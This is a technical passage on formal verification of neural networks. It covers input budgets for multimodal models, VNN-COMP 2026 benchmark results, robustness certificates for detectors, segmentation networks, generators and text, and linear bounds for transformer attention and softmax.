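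Another restriction is that a specification can only express whether some combination of inputs satisfies all the conditions. This is enough to check that no permitted photograph and caption together produce a wrong answer, but not that every permitted photograph has at least one permitted caption that the model accepts. A counterexample to the second property would be a photograph for which all the captions fail, and the language has no universal quantifier to express this. If the list of captions is short, the user can declare one copy of the network for each caption and give every copy the same photograph.

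The language's only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication. These are enough to limit L2 distance, since the user can limit the sum of the squared changes instead. Sines and square roots require extra layers in the network. Tools need not support the whole language. Ladner and colleagues report that tools handled most of the new specifications in 2026 and fell back on version 1.0 when a specification used a feature they did not support. This fallback was available for all 24 benchmarks in the main track, which came in both versions, but four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0.

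### Separate limits or a shared budget

The ACAS Xu box already combines feet, radians and feet per second. Nobody had to decide how many feet equal one radian, because each coordinate has its own limits. The same approach works for modalities. Jain and colleagues define the permitted changes by giving each modality i a limit of its own:

‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ for every i,

where δᵢ is the change and ‖δᵢ‖ its size. What it means to add a change also depends on the modality. For an image it means adding numbers to pixel values, while for text it means replacing tokens or shifting embeddings.

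Separate limits let every modality change by its full amount at the same time. The alternative is a shared budget. For two modalities, with changes of size d₁ and d₂, this could be

d₁/ε₁ + d₂/ε₂ ≤ 1.

A change that uses 70% of the image's limit then leaves 30% of the sound's.

Under a shared budget, the ratio of ε₁ to ε₂ determines which changes to the two inputs count as equal. If the limits are 0.01 for pixels and 0.001 for sound, a pixel change of 0.005 uses as much of the budget as a sound change of 0.0005. There is no correct ratio. Experiments could measure when people start to notice each kind of change, but how noticeable a change is differs from how likely or how harmful it is. Rescaling all the inputs to run from 0 to 1 is still a choice of ratio, because the rescaling then sets it.

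The two-input example shows how much the form of the budget matters. Its output y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. Suppose x₁ comes from a camera and x₂ from a microphone, and both are normally 0.5, so y = 0.

| Permitted changes | Largest y |
|---|---|
| x₁ alone, by up to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₂ alone, by up to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both, by up to 0.2 each | 0.4 |
| Both, by up to 0.2 in total | 0.2 |
| Both, with an L2 distance of up to 0.2 | 0.28 |

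The property y ≤ 0.3 holds when either input changes alone but fails when both may change by 0.2. Proofs that let only one modality change at a time therefore do not prove a property for simultaneous changes. A proof with separate limits on both inputs also covers the shared budget with the same ε₁ and ε₂, because the shared budget permits only a subset of those changes.

Separate limits suit unrelated faults, since rain on a camera lens, for example, doesn't reduce the error in a microphone. A shared budget makes more sense for an attacker who must divide limited resources. When it is unclear which applies, separate limits are safer, though a tool may then fail to prove a property that would hold under the shared budget.

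Linear relaxation can handle both separate limits and a shared budget. It produces a linear function of the inputs, from which the tool can calculate the most that each modality could add by changing alone, S₁ for the first and S₂ for the second. With separate limits, the two together can add S₁ + S₂. With a shared budget, an attacker does best by using all of it on the more effective modality, which adds only the larger of S₁ and S₂. Sharing the budget can therefore reduce the bound on the increase by up to half, as it does in the example.

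Interval propagation gains nothing from a shared budget, because the smallest box around the permitted changes is the one with separate limits. A user can still recover most of the benefit by covering the set with several boxes. In the example, four boxes are enough to cover a total change of 0.2:

| Box | Limit on the change to x₁ | Limit on the change to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
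| 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The two limits add up to 0.25 in every row, so linear relaxation proves y ≤ 0.25 for all four. Ten boxes of the same kind give 0.22.

Shared budgets are awkward to write in VNN-LIB because version 2.0 has no variables other than the values in the networks. For the photograph with ten metadata values, separate limits require about 300,000 inequalities. A shared budget requires about six million, because it has to relate every pixel value to every metadata value.

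### Changing words and pixels together

The number of changed words is always a whole number, which can make a shared budget easier to verify. Suppose the earlier 20-word sentence, in which up to two words may change and each has four alternatives, is now the caption of a photograph. There are 3,121 possible captions. With separate limits, any of them may accompany any permitted change to the image, so a tool that checks the captions one by one needs 3,121 proofs, each for a box of images.

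If each changed word instead uses half of a shared budget, the image may change by its full limit ε with the original caption, and by ε/2 with each of the 80 captions that differ in one word. The other 3,040 captions differ in two words and use up the budget, so the image cannot change and each caption needs only one run of the network. This leaves 81 proofs, which take less than an hour and a half at one minute each, compared with 52 hours for separate limits.

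This saving depends on how much of the budget a changed word uses. If changing one word uses the entire budget, a single proof and 80 runs are enough, but the result no longer covers any input in which both a word and the image change.

### Sensors that observe the same object

Neither kind of limit accounts for any relationship between the modalities beyond the size of their changes, although modalities are often closely related because they describe the same thing.

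Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the two-input example are two sensors' readings of the same object, each accurate to within 0.05. The true value can be anywhere between 0 and 1, but the readings never differ by more than 0.1, so y is at most 0.1. A specification that gives only each sensor's range also allows x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which raises the maximum of y to 1. This counterexample is spurious because two working sensors never give these readings together.

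One linear constraint repairs the specification:

−0.1 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.1.

An SMT solver, a mixed-integer optimiser or a star-set tool can add this constraint and prove y ≤ 0.1. With linear relaxation, the result depends on when the tool applies the constraint. If the tool first bounds z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁ using the separate input ranges, both lie between −1 and 1, and the relaxation gives y ≤ 1, as before. Applying the constraint to this bound changes nothing, because the inputs have already cancelled out. If the tool applies the constraint from the start, z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the same calculation gives y ≤ 0.1.

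For a tool that accepts only boxes, the user can describe the input with two new variables, s between 0 and 1 and d between −0.1 and 0.1, whose allowed values form a box. The user then adds a first layer that computes x₁ = s and x₂ = s + d. If the tool merges this layer with the next one, z₁ becomes −d and z₂ becomes d, and linear relaxation again proves y ≤ 0.1. The generators used for images likewise compute many related inputs from a few shared numbers.

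A proof of this kind assumes that both sensors work. If one fails, the readings can differ by more than 0.1, and the proof no longer applies. This matters because engineers often install a second sensor in case the first one fails. They can check the constraint at runtime and raise an alarm when the readings violate it, but they need a separate specification for what the network should do then.

### Captions that match photographs

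No comparable formula defines when a caption matches a photograph. If a specification permits 1,000 photographs and 1,000 captions, and each photograph has one correct caption, then 99.9% of the million possible pairs are mismatched. A verifier that treats the two inputs as independent must also prove the property for the mismatched pairs, for which the right output is often unclear. For example, the instruction "let the van pass the bus" has no correct response on an empty road.

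The most reliable solution is to fix one of the inputs. A person can write a list of captions for one photograph, and the tool can verify the network under small changes to the photograph with each caption in turn. The person has then approved every pair in the specification, as long as the changes are too small to alter what the photograph shows. The proof covers only those captions and small changes to that photograph.

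A VNN-LIB 2.0 specification can also state the relation with another network. It could include CLIP, which gives images and texts comparable embeddings, as a second network that receives the same photograph and caption. It would then require the similarity between the two embeddings to exceed a threshold. For an image of the size in the earlier example, it takes 150,528 equations just to state that both networks receive the same picture.

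The condition would then mean that CLIP rates the pair as a match, so the proof would leave out correct pairs that CLIP rates too low. The verifier considers every image in the input set, including any that fool CLIP, so its counterexamples may still be mismatched pairs. The verifier would also need useful bounds for CLIP, which is itself a large network.

### The smart_turn_multimodal benchmark

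VNN-COMP 2026 included one benchmark with "multimodal" in its name, smart_turn_multimodal_2026, which has one network and 50 properties, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per property. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of the benchmark when they published their report, so they do not say what the network does or which inputs may change. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found counterexamples to all 50 properties, and no other tool scored. PyRAT, whose developers had extended it to handle multiple inputs, entered the benchmark but settled none of the properties.

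These are α,β-CROWN's results on the four benchmarks that came only in version 2.0, each with 50 properties:

| Benchmark | Proved | Refuted | Tools that scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 34 | 16 | 5 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46 | 4 | 4 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| smart_turn_multimodal | 0 | 50 | 2 |

The refutations are solid evidence about this network because the organisers checked the counterexamples. The results also show that two tools can read this kind of specification and search for violations within the time limit.

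These results are no evidence that any tool can prove a property of a multi-modal network. A tool can find a counterexample just by trying inputs and adjusting them towards a violation, whereas a proof needs bounds that hold through both encoders and the fusion step. The benchmark could not test this because all 50 properties were false. The same is true of the monotonic ACAS Xu benchmark, even though its networks are small and take a single kind of input, so a lack of proofs may have nothing to do with modalities.

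The results also do not show that the network is unusually fragile. Almost any network fails if the permitted changes are large enough, and if the limits on its inputs are independent, some counterexamples may combine inputs that never occur together. It is also unclear whether fusion contributes to the failures, because changing one modality may be enough to cause them. Anyone with the benchmark files could test this by holding one input constant and repeating the search. Reducing the limits until some of the properties hold would give the tools true properties to prove.

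### Certificates for fusion models

Some methods for multi-modal networks certify, with a stated confidence, the most common answer over many randomly altered copies of an input, without computing bounds through the layers.

MMCert, by Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), assumes that an attacker can change only a limited number of elements in each modality, such as pixels in a colour image and in a depth image, but can give them any values. It runs the network many times, each time on only a small random sample of elements from each modality. The changed elements can affect only the runs whose samples include at least one of them. If a run has probability p of including one, the attack can lower the leading answer's share of runs by at most p and raise any other answer's share by at most p. The leading answer cannot change if it is ahead by more than 2p.

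Suppose both images have 10,000 pixels, each run samples 100 pixels from each image, and the attacker may change five pixels in each. The probability that a sample misses any one changed pixel is about 99%, and the probability that it misses all ten is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. This makes p a little under 10%, so a lead of 20 percentage points is enough.

The counts of changed elements need no common unit, but the sampling rates still set an exchange rate between modalities. If each run used 1,000 pixels of the depth image instead of 100, one changed depth pixel would raise p about as much as ten changed colour pixels. The choice of sampling rates therefore determines which modality gets more protection. Wang and colleagues tested their method on finding the road in driving scenes and on recognising emotions, and it gave stronger guarantees than a single-modality method they had adapted for comparison.

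MMCert lets the attacker change the two modalities independently, while COMMIT, by Huang, Chu and colleagues (2024), certifies systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner against physical movements, such as the rotation or shift of a vehicle. One movement changes both the picture and the laser scan, so COMMIT can describe both changes by the movement's angle or distance. It divides the range of movements into a grid and adds different amounts of noise to the data from the two sensors. Huang and colleagues evaluated it in CARLA, a driving simulator, where both sensors record the same simulated scene. On a real road, the camera and the scanner may be slightly misaligned or record at different moments, and a certificate for the movement alone does not cover those errors.

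## Structured outputs: boxes, masks, images and sentences

A class label is the easiest output to verify. If c is the correct class and y_c is its score, the output condition is

y_c − y_j > 0 for every other class j,

which is a short list of linear inequalities. Other outputs have no such list. An object detector produces any number of bounding boxes, a segmentation network labels every pixel, an image generator produces a picture, and a language model writes text. For each of these, somebody has to decide which outputs are acceptable and then express the decision in operations that a verifier can handle.

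### Overlap and duplicates

A bounding box is a rectangle around an object in an image, unrelated to the boxes used as input sets. A detection network computes a fixed number of candidate bounding boxes, each with four coordinates, a confidence score and usually a score for each class. An ordinary program then discards the candidates with low confidence and removes duplicates, since several candidates usually surround the same object.

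Intersection over union (IoU) is the standard measure of how well two bounding boxes agree. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. If a 10 by 10 square moves two units to the right, the old and new squares share an area of 80 and together cover 120, which gives an IoU of about 0.67.

Detectors usually remove duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, deletes every other candidate whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and then repeats with those that remain. Small changes in confidence can change how many objects are reported. Suppose that candidate B overlaps both A and C by more than the threshold, but A and C hardly overlap each other. If A has the highest confidence, it eliminates only B, leaving two objects, whereas if B has the highest confidence,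 it eliminates both A and C, leaving one.

### The YOLO benchmark

YOLO ("you only look once") is a popular family of detectors. The VNN-COMP YOLO benchmark uses a version of YOLOv2 in which a much smaller network processes the image. The network divides a 52 by 52 pixel colour image into a 13 by 13 grid and computes five candidates for each cell, 845 in total. Each candidate consists of 25 numbers, so the full output is 21,125 numbers.

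The condition is much simpler than this output. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, at least one candidate must still predict the same object class, with a confidence above a preset threshold, for every permitted change to the image. A tool can prove this by finding a single candidate that passes throughout the input set, which takes about 20 linear inequalities, one for the confidence and the rest for the class. A counterexample must be a single image on which every candidate fails.

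In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each, and PyRAT proved 50. SuperSimple, which does not branch, proved eight. No tool found a counterexample, so six properties remain open.

These proofs don't cover the object's location. A candidate still labelled "pedestrian" satisfies the condition even if it has shrunk to cover only one shoe. The proofs also don't cover the removal of duplicates, because the condition applies to the network's raw output. If the program compares candidates of all classes, a more confident candidate with a different label may remove the one in the proof. If it compares only candidates of the same class, some candidate with the right label survives, but it may be in a worse position. The condition also allows false detections, although detecting a pedestrian who isn't there could make a car brake on a motorway.

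Four tools settled all 39 properties of another detection benchmark, cctsdb_yolo, proving 11 and finding counterexamples to 28. Only two of the benchmark's inputs can vary, which probably helped. Its creators had not supplied a description by the time of the competition report, so it is unclear what the proofs establish.

### Proving where the object is

An aircraft that lands by camera depends on locating the runway correctly. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) requires the predicted bounding box to have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the true box for every permitted change to the image. This condition is not linear, because IoU is a ratio of areas, and areas are computed by multiplying coordinates.

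The method first uses an ordinary verifier to compute an interval for each of the four predicted coordinates. It then separately calculates the lowest IoU that any bounding box with coordinates in those intervals can have.

Suppose the true bounding box is a 10 by 10 square and each predicted coordinate may be off by up to 1 in either direction. The obvious calculation applies interval arithmetic to each operation in the formula for intersection over union (IoU). The intersection is at least 8 × 8 = 64. The predicted box's area is at most 12 × 12 = 144, so the union is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180. The resulting lower bound on IoU is 64/180, or about 0.36, which is too low to prove the property.

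No single prediction has an IoU this low, because the intersection of 64 comes from the smallest possible prediction and the area of 144 from the largest. Cohen and colleagues avoid this mistake by observing that IoU rises whenever one coordinate moves towards its true value, whatever the other three are. The minimum therefore occurs when every coordinate is at one end of its interval, which leaves only 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check. In the example, the worst is the 8 by 8 square, with an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64, so the property holds.

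They tested both calculations on 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, using CROWN for the first step. The table gives the share of images for which each calculation proved the property.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Interval arithmetic | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |

The improvement is large, and the second step takes a negligible share of the computing time. But the pixel changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0004 is about a tenth of the difference between two neighbouring grey levels. The network is also small and outputs four numbers. It always predicts one runway, so there are no duplicates to remove. Cohen and colleagues leave duplicate removal and full YOLO models to future work.

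The predictions were least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. This may be partly because a distant runway has a smaller bounding box, and the same coordinate error lowers the IoU of a small box more. An error of 1 in each coordinate can reduce the IoU of a 10 by 10 square to 0.64, but that of a 100 by 100 square only to 0.96.

In a real landing system, a second network receives the part of the image inside the bounding box and locates the runway's corners. Cohen and colleagues combine their results with another group's proofs for such a network by taking the smaller of the two permitted noise levels. For white noise, these are 0.0002 for the detector and 0.00000001 for the second network, so the pair tolerates almost no noise. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because noise that shifts the bounding box changes which part of the image the second network receives, and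 a proof that allows only noise in a fixed crop does not cover this change.

Later work extends parts of this approach. *COMMIT* (2024), the method for cameras and laser scanners, includes a lower bound on the IoU of three-dimensional bounding boxes, which have seven parameters because they can also rotate. According to the survey in *LipSSD* (2026), Nirala and Sarkar trained a modified YOLOv2 runway detector to have tight interval bounds and certified it on images of 128 by 128 pixels. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) checks whether networks that locate several points on an object, such as an aircraft, satisfy a joint condition on all the points. It proves more cases than an earlier method, but its success rate falls quickly as more objects partly cover the aircraft.

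### Labelling every pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. One network trained on CamVid, a collection of street scenes, uses 12 classes and images of 720 by 960 pixels, so it produces 691,200 labels and 8,294,400 scores per image.

Each label is an ordinary classification, so the simplest approach is to verify each pixel separately. In 2021, Tran, Pal and colleagues did this by extending the star sets of the tool NNV to segmentation networks. The tool computes lower and upper limits for each class's score from the star set of possible outputs. If one class's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the others, the pixel's label cannot change within the input set. Otherwise, the tool marks the pixel as unknown. This produces a map of robust and unknown pixels, often summarised as the percentage that are robust.

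These guarantees are certain, so any number of them hold at the same time. With statistical guarantees for single pixels, the chance that at least one is false can grow with the number of pixels. If each of 691,200 pixels has a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, we should expect about 691 false certificates. To keep the chance of any false certificate below 1%, the usual calculation requires a chance of about one in 70 million for each pixel.

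Star sets, on the other hand, do not scale to large segmentation networks. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, use a statistical method that handles all the pixels at once. It is called conformal inference, and needs only the ability to run the network on random samples from the input set:

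1. Run the network on a first batch of samples, and record the largest deviation of each score from a central value.
2. For any further output, divide each score's deviation by that recorded maximum. Let R be the largest of these ratios.
3. Compute R for a second batch of samples, and choose one of the highest values as the limit.

A limit on R bounds all eight million scores at once, so one statistical guarantee is enough. Suppose the second batch has 8,000 samples and the limit is their second-highest value of R. Let q be the value that R stays below for exactly 99.9% of random inputs. On average, eight of the 8,000 samples exceed q. The limit is lower than q only if at most one sample exceeds q, which has a probability of about 0.3%. So with 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of random inputs give outputs within the limit. With 200,000 samples and the third-highest value, the limit holds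 for at least 99.99% of random inputs with 99.9999% confidence.

This limit defines a box around the scores, which is loose because it lets every score vary separately. Hashemi and colleagues therefore train a small ReLU network to imitate the large one and use NNV to compute the small network's possible outputs. They apply the conformal method only to the difference between the two networks' outputs, and enlarge the small network's output set by the resulting box. This box is small if the small network imitates the large one well.

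In a follow-up, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, point out that the small network can be a poor imitation, and that NNV runs out of memory when many pixels may change. They replace it with a simpler construction. They take the outputs for up to 4,000 sampled images, compress them to fewer dimensions, and form the smallest convex region around them. The approximation of any new output is the nearest point in this region, and the conformal method again bounds the error. These are their results, all for 99.9% of inputs with 99.7% confidence:

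| Images | Parameters | Output scores | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 5.6 minutes |
| Retinal scans (OCTA-500) | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 18.3 minutes |

### What the statistical method gives up

The star-set proofs hold for every input in the set, while the conformal guarantee holds only for a share of inputs drawn at random from it. Like other bounds on a failure rate, the conformal guarantee is better suited to random faults, such as sensor noise with a known distribution, than to attacks.

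In the experiments, some of the permitted changes darken selected bright pixels by varying amounts. Suppose an attack works only if 20 particular values all lie in the upper half of their range. If the values are independent and uniform, a random sample meets this condition about once in a million times, so 8,000 samples will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can choose those values deliberately. Hashemi and colleagues call the permitted changes "adversarial examples", but their guarantee does not apply to changes that an adversary selects. They say that the guarantee is not deterministic, and offer it for networks where deterministic methods fail.

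The distinction also matters when interpreting tool results, because the conformal method is among the techniques that Ladner and colleagues list as available to NNV and its successor n2v in the competition. They note that it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Conformal methods can also use real photographs as samples, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) does to measure the location error of YOLO runway detectors. The resulting guarantee applies to new photographs from the same source, whereas Hashemi and colleagues' guarantee applies to random changes to one image.

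### Conditions on the whole mask

Users often don't need a separate proof for every pixel's label. A car can still drive if the labels of a few pixels at the edge of the road change. Slides from ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, propose two questions about the whole mask instead: how much noise it takes to reduce the share of correct pixels by 30 percentage points, and how low that share can fall under noise of a given size.

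The slides use 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never moves further than their input, measured here in L2 distance. This property leads to a simple bound. Let m be the margin by which a pixel's highest score exceeds the next. To change the label, the pixel's scores must move by at least m/√2. An input change of size ε moves all the scores together by at most ε, and squared distances add up across pixels. The pixels that change must therefore satisfy

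sum of m²/2 ≤ ε².

Suppose ε is 0.25 and every pixel in a 100,000-pixel mask has a margin of 0.01. A pixel-by-pixel analysis would report every pixel as unknown, because 0.01/√2 is far below 0.25 and no pixel is provably robust when checked alone. But each pixel that changes uses up (0.01/√2)² = 0.00005 of a total of ε² = 0.0625, so at most 1,250 pixels, or 1.25% of the mask, can change at once.

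This guarantee holds with certainty and takes little computation. However, it requires a network built and trained to be 1-Lipschitz, and it counts mislabelling a pedestrian as no worse than mislabelling the same number of sky pixels.

### Generated images

A picture of a car 20 metres ahead is as hard to define in an output condition as in an input set, so the cGAN benchmark at VNN-COMP uses a second network to evaluate the generated pictures. The generator takes a distance and four noise values and produces a picture of the road with a vehicle at that distance. The discriminator takes the picture and outputs a score for how real it looks and an estimate of the distance. The benchmark joins the two networks into one with five inputs and two outputs, so the verifier never has to handle a condition on pixels.

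The condition requires the estimated distance to stay in a range with the same centre as the range of requested distances, but slightly wider. An estimate can therefore meet the condition without matching the request. If requests may vary by 1 metre either way and estimates by 1.2 metres, a request at one end can produce an allowed estimate at the other, 2.2 metres away.

There are eight networks, some with vision transformers, and 21 properties. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved eight properties and refuted 12, leaving one open.

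The discriminator is the oracle here, so a proof is only as reliable as its estimates. If it estimates 20 metres for a grey smudge, the generator can produce smudges and still satisfy the property. This is a real possibility because the two networks were trained together and the condition does not use the discriminator's score for how real the picture looks. Counterexamples are ambiguous for the same reason, since either the generator put the vehicle in the wrong place or the discriminator gave a wrong estimate for a good picture. Someone has to look at the picture to find out which.

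### Physical plans

The power-grid benchmark also computes its condition in extra layers, but these contain equations from physics instead of a trained network. The main network's plan for meeting the demand for electricity has to satisfy four kinds of constraint:

- at every junction, the power flowing in equals the power flowing out
- no line carries more than its limit
- every generator stays within its range
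- every voltage stays within its range.

The first two are nonlinear. In a simplified model of a line without losses, for example, the power it carries is

P = (V₁V₂/X) sin(θ₁ − θ₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its ends, θ₁ and θ₂ are their phase angles, and X is a constant of the line called its reactance. VNN-LIB has no sine function, so the equations have to be in the network file. The verifier then checks that the worst violation stays below a tolerance.

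α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 properties, with 62 proofs and six counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40. The proportion of true properties is partly a result of selection, because the creators adjusted the tolerances and input ranges until a simple attack no longer found violations.

Engineers can check these layers against a textbook, which is impossible for a discriminator. The equations could still be copied incorrectly, or the grid data could contain errors, such as a wrong value of X. The researchers also note that their changes to the demand do not exactly follow physical laws. The condition covers only whether the plan is feasible, so a network that always predicted a feasible but expensive plan would pass, even though the original task was to find the cheapest feasible one.

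### Generated text

A language model produces text in a loop. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a program chooses one token and appends it to the input for the next step. The loop ends when the program chooses an end-of-text token or the text reaches a maximum length.

Generated text is difficult to verify because the choice of a token is discontinuous. If "turn" scores 2.001 and "do" scores 2.000, a program that always takes the highest score outputs "turn", but a tiny change to the input can reverse the order. The next step then starts from a different word, so almost identical inputs can lead to the replies "turn right" and "do not turn right". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 steps, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts, but this number alone is not the obstacle, since an image has even more possible values.

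Bound propagation works as long as the bounds leave only one possible token at each step. When they leave several tokens, the tool can continue separately with each, but three possible tokens at every step give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ texts after 100 steps. Alternatively, it can continue with a single region that encloses the embeddings of all the possible tokens. As with the two words and the unit square, most of that region corresponds to no token, and the error grows with every step.

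The tool avoids all this when it has to prove that the model always writes one particular reply, because it can assume at each step that the model has written the earlier tokens of that reply. It then has to prove only that the right token scores highest at each of the 100 steps. This amounts to 100 classification problems with 99,999 inequalities each, or about ten million in total. If the model could choose a different token at any step, the proof fails there, so the tool never needs to follow the alternatives.

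But this condition is usually too strict, because most questions have several good replies. For example, changing "yes, you can turn right" to "a right turn is possible" is harmless. If the driving assistant must answer with the single token "yes" or "no", its output is a class label, and the short list of inequalities is enough.

Many systems also choose tokens at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, so the same input can produce different replies. Verification then concerns the probability that an oracle accepts the reply.

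### Center smoothing

For many outputs, it is easier to define the distance between two of them than to define which ones are correct. The distance can be 1 − IoU for bounding boxes, the share of pixels that differ for masks, or the number of word edits needed to turn one sentence into another. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) is a general method that guarantees, with a stated confidence, that a small change to the input moves the output by at most a certain distance.

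The method runs the network on many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise. It then looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, where a ball is the set of all outputs within some distance of a centre. The system returns the centre of this ball, c, as its answer.

Suppose the input moves by an L2 distance equal to the standard deviation of the noise. The basic theorem behind smoothing methods then implies that any set containing more than 84.1% of the noisy outputs before the move contains more than half of them afterwards. The guarantee follows in a few steps:

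1. Choose a radius R so that the ball around c contains more than 84.1% of the noisy outputs for the original input.
2. For the changed input, this ball still contains more than half. The smallest ball that contains half, with centre c′, therefore has a radius of at most R.
3. One ball contains more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, so they have some output z in common.
4. The distance from c to c′ is at most the distance from c to z plus the distance from z to c′, which is at most 2R.

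Finding the smallest ball exactly is usually impractical, so the program picks the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This can double the radius of the ball around c′, which raises the limit to 3R. If most of a detector's noisy bounding boxes have an IoU of at least 0.9 with the central one, R is 0.1, and the answer after any permitted change has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the answer before it.

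The method treats the network as a black box, so the network's size and architecture do not matter, but each answer takes many runs. *LipSSD* reports that median smoothing, a related method designed for detectors, originally used 2,000 runs per detection. As with other guarantees based on random noise, this guarantee applies to the central answer, not to any single run, and the central answer may be stable but wrong.

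For text, the weak point of the guarantee is its distance measure. If the noisy replies are all worded differently, R is so large that the guarantee excludes almost nothing. Even a small R may not protect the meaning. For example, a guarantee of at most three word edits would allow "turn right" to become "do not turn right", which takes two edits, but would rule out the harmless rewording "take the next street on the right", which takes six.

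## Verifying transformers from the inside

Black-box methods can only run a network, so a proof that covers every input has to follow the computation through the layers. Nearly all language models and many vision models use transformer layers, which multiply uncertain values by each other. The classic methods handle ReLU networks, which multiply uncertain values only by constants.

### How attention works

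A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors, one for each token or image patch. In an attention layer, weighted sums turn each vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. For position i, the layer then computes

score: aᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

weight: sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / (exp(aᵢ₁) + … + exp(aᵢₙ))

output: oᵢ = sᵢ₁v₁ + … + sᵢₙvₙ

where d is the length of a query and n is the number of positions. The formula for the weights is called softmax. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output is an average of the values in which some positions count more than others. A layer usually has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

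A verifier has to bound five operations in a transformer that a plain ReLU network lacks: the product of a query and a key, the exponential in softmax, the division by the sum of exponentials, the product of attention weights and values, and the division by a standard deviation in layer normalization.

### Bounding a product

Suppose x lies between lₓ and uₓ, and y between l_y and u_y. Then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, because neither factor can. Multiplying it out gives a linear lower bound on xy, and the other three corners of the rectangle give one more lower bound and two upper bounds:

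xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y

xy ≥ u_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓu_y

xy ≤ l_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓl_y

xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓu_y

These are the McCormick bounds. No linear bounds that hold on the whole rectangle are tighter, but they can still be loose when x and y are related. If both lie between −1 and 1, the lower bounds are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. If x and y are also always equal, their product is x², which is never negative, but both lower bounds are −1 at x = y = 0. The bounds are loose because they also have to hold at points that never occur, such as x = 1 and y = −1.

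A tool that uses only one of the two lower bounds does even worse. With x + y − 1 alone, setting y = x gives 2x − 1, which falls to −3, whereas simple intervals would give −1. The average of the two lower bounds is −1 everywhere, so the tool can get a tighter bound by choosing the mixture well. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjustable bounds for transformers, and one version mixes linear bounds from earlier work. The method verified many instances that existing methods could not, and its bounds had a larger advantage in deeper networks.

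Equal factors are an extreme case, but queries and keys are always related because they are computed from the same input. When a token attends to itself, its query and key are both functions of the same vector.

Another solution is to keep the product as a polynomial. If x and y both equal a symbol e between −1 and 1, then xy = e², which a tool can bound exactly between 0 and 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with an extension of zonotopes that allows products of the shared symbols. On the first layer of a small transformer, the method certified on average about 28 percentage points more cases than CROWN. But multiplying two expressions with 100 terms each gives 10,000 terms, so the tool keeps the largest and encloses the rest in an interval.

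### Bounding softmax and normalisation

Suppose there are two tokens, and each score lies between 0 and 1. Each exponential then lies between 1 and 2.72, and their sum between 2 and 5.44. Dividing these intervals puts the first weight between 0.18 and 1.36, although no weight can exceed 1. The mistake is to treat the top and the bottom of the fraction as independent when both contain exp(a₁). Dividing both by exp(a₁) gives

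s₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(a₂ − a₁)).

Since a₂ − a₁ lies between −1 and 1, the weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, which is exact.

Bounding each weight separately also ignores that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the first weight lies between 0.45 and 0.7, the second between 0.1 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. These bounds alone would allow the second weight to exceed the first. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.65, so the second is at most 0.35, and the first token always receives more attention than the second. Zhang and colleagues include the sum constraint in their bounds.

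A verifier often needs only the largest value of a weighted sum c₁s₁ + … + cₙsₙ, where the coefficients c come from the later layers. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proves that if each score has a lower and upper limit, the sum is largest when every score is at one of its limits. Raising a token's score increases the sum if its coefficient is above the current weighted average, and decreases it if the coefficient is below. The tool can sort the tokens from largest to smallest coefficient, set the first few scores to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits, and try each cut-off point. For 1,000 tokens, this means checking about 1,000 combinations instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The result is exact when the scores can vary independently within their limits, but it doesn't account for how the scores depend on one another.

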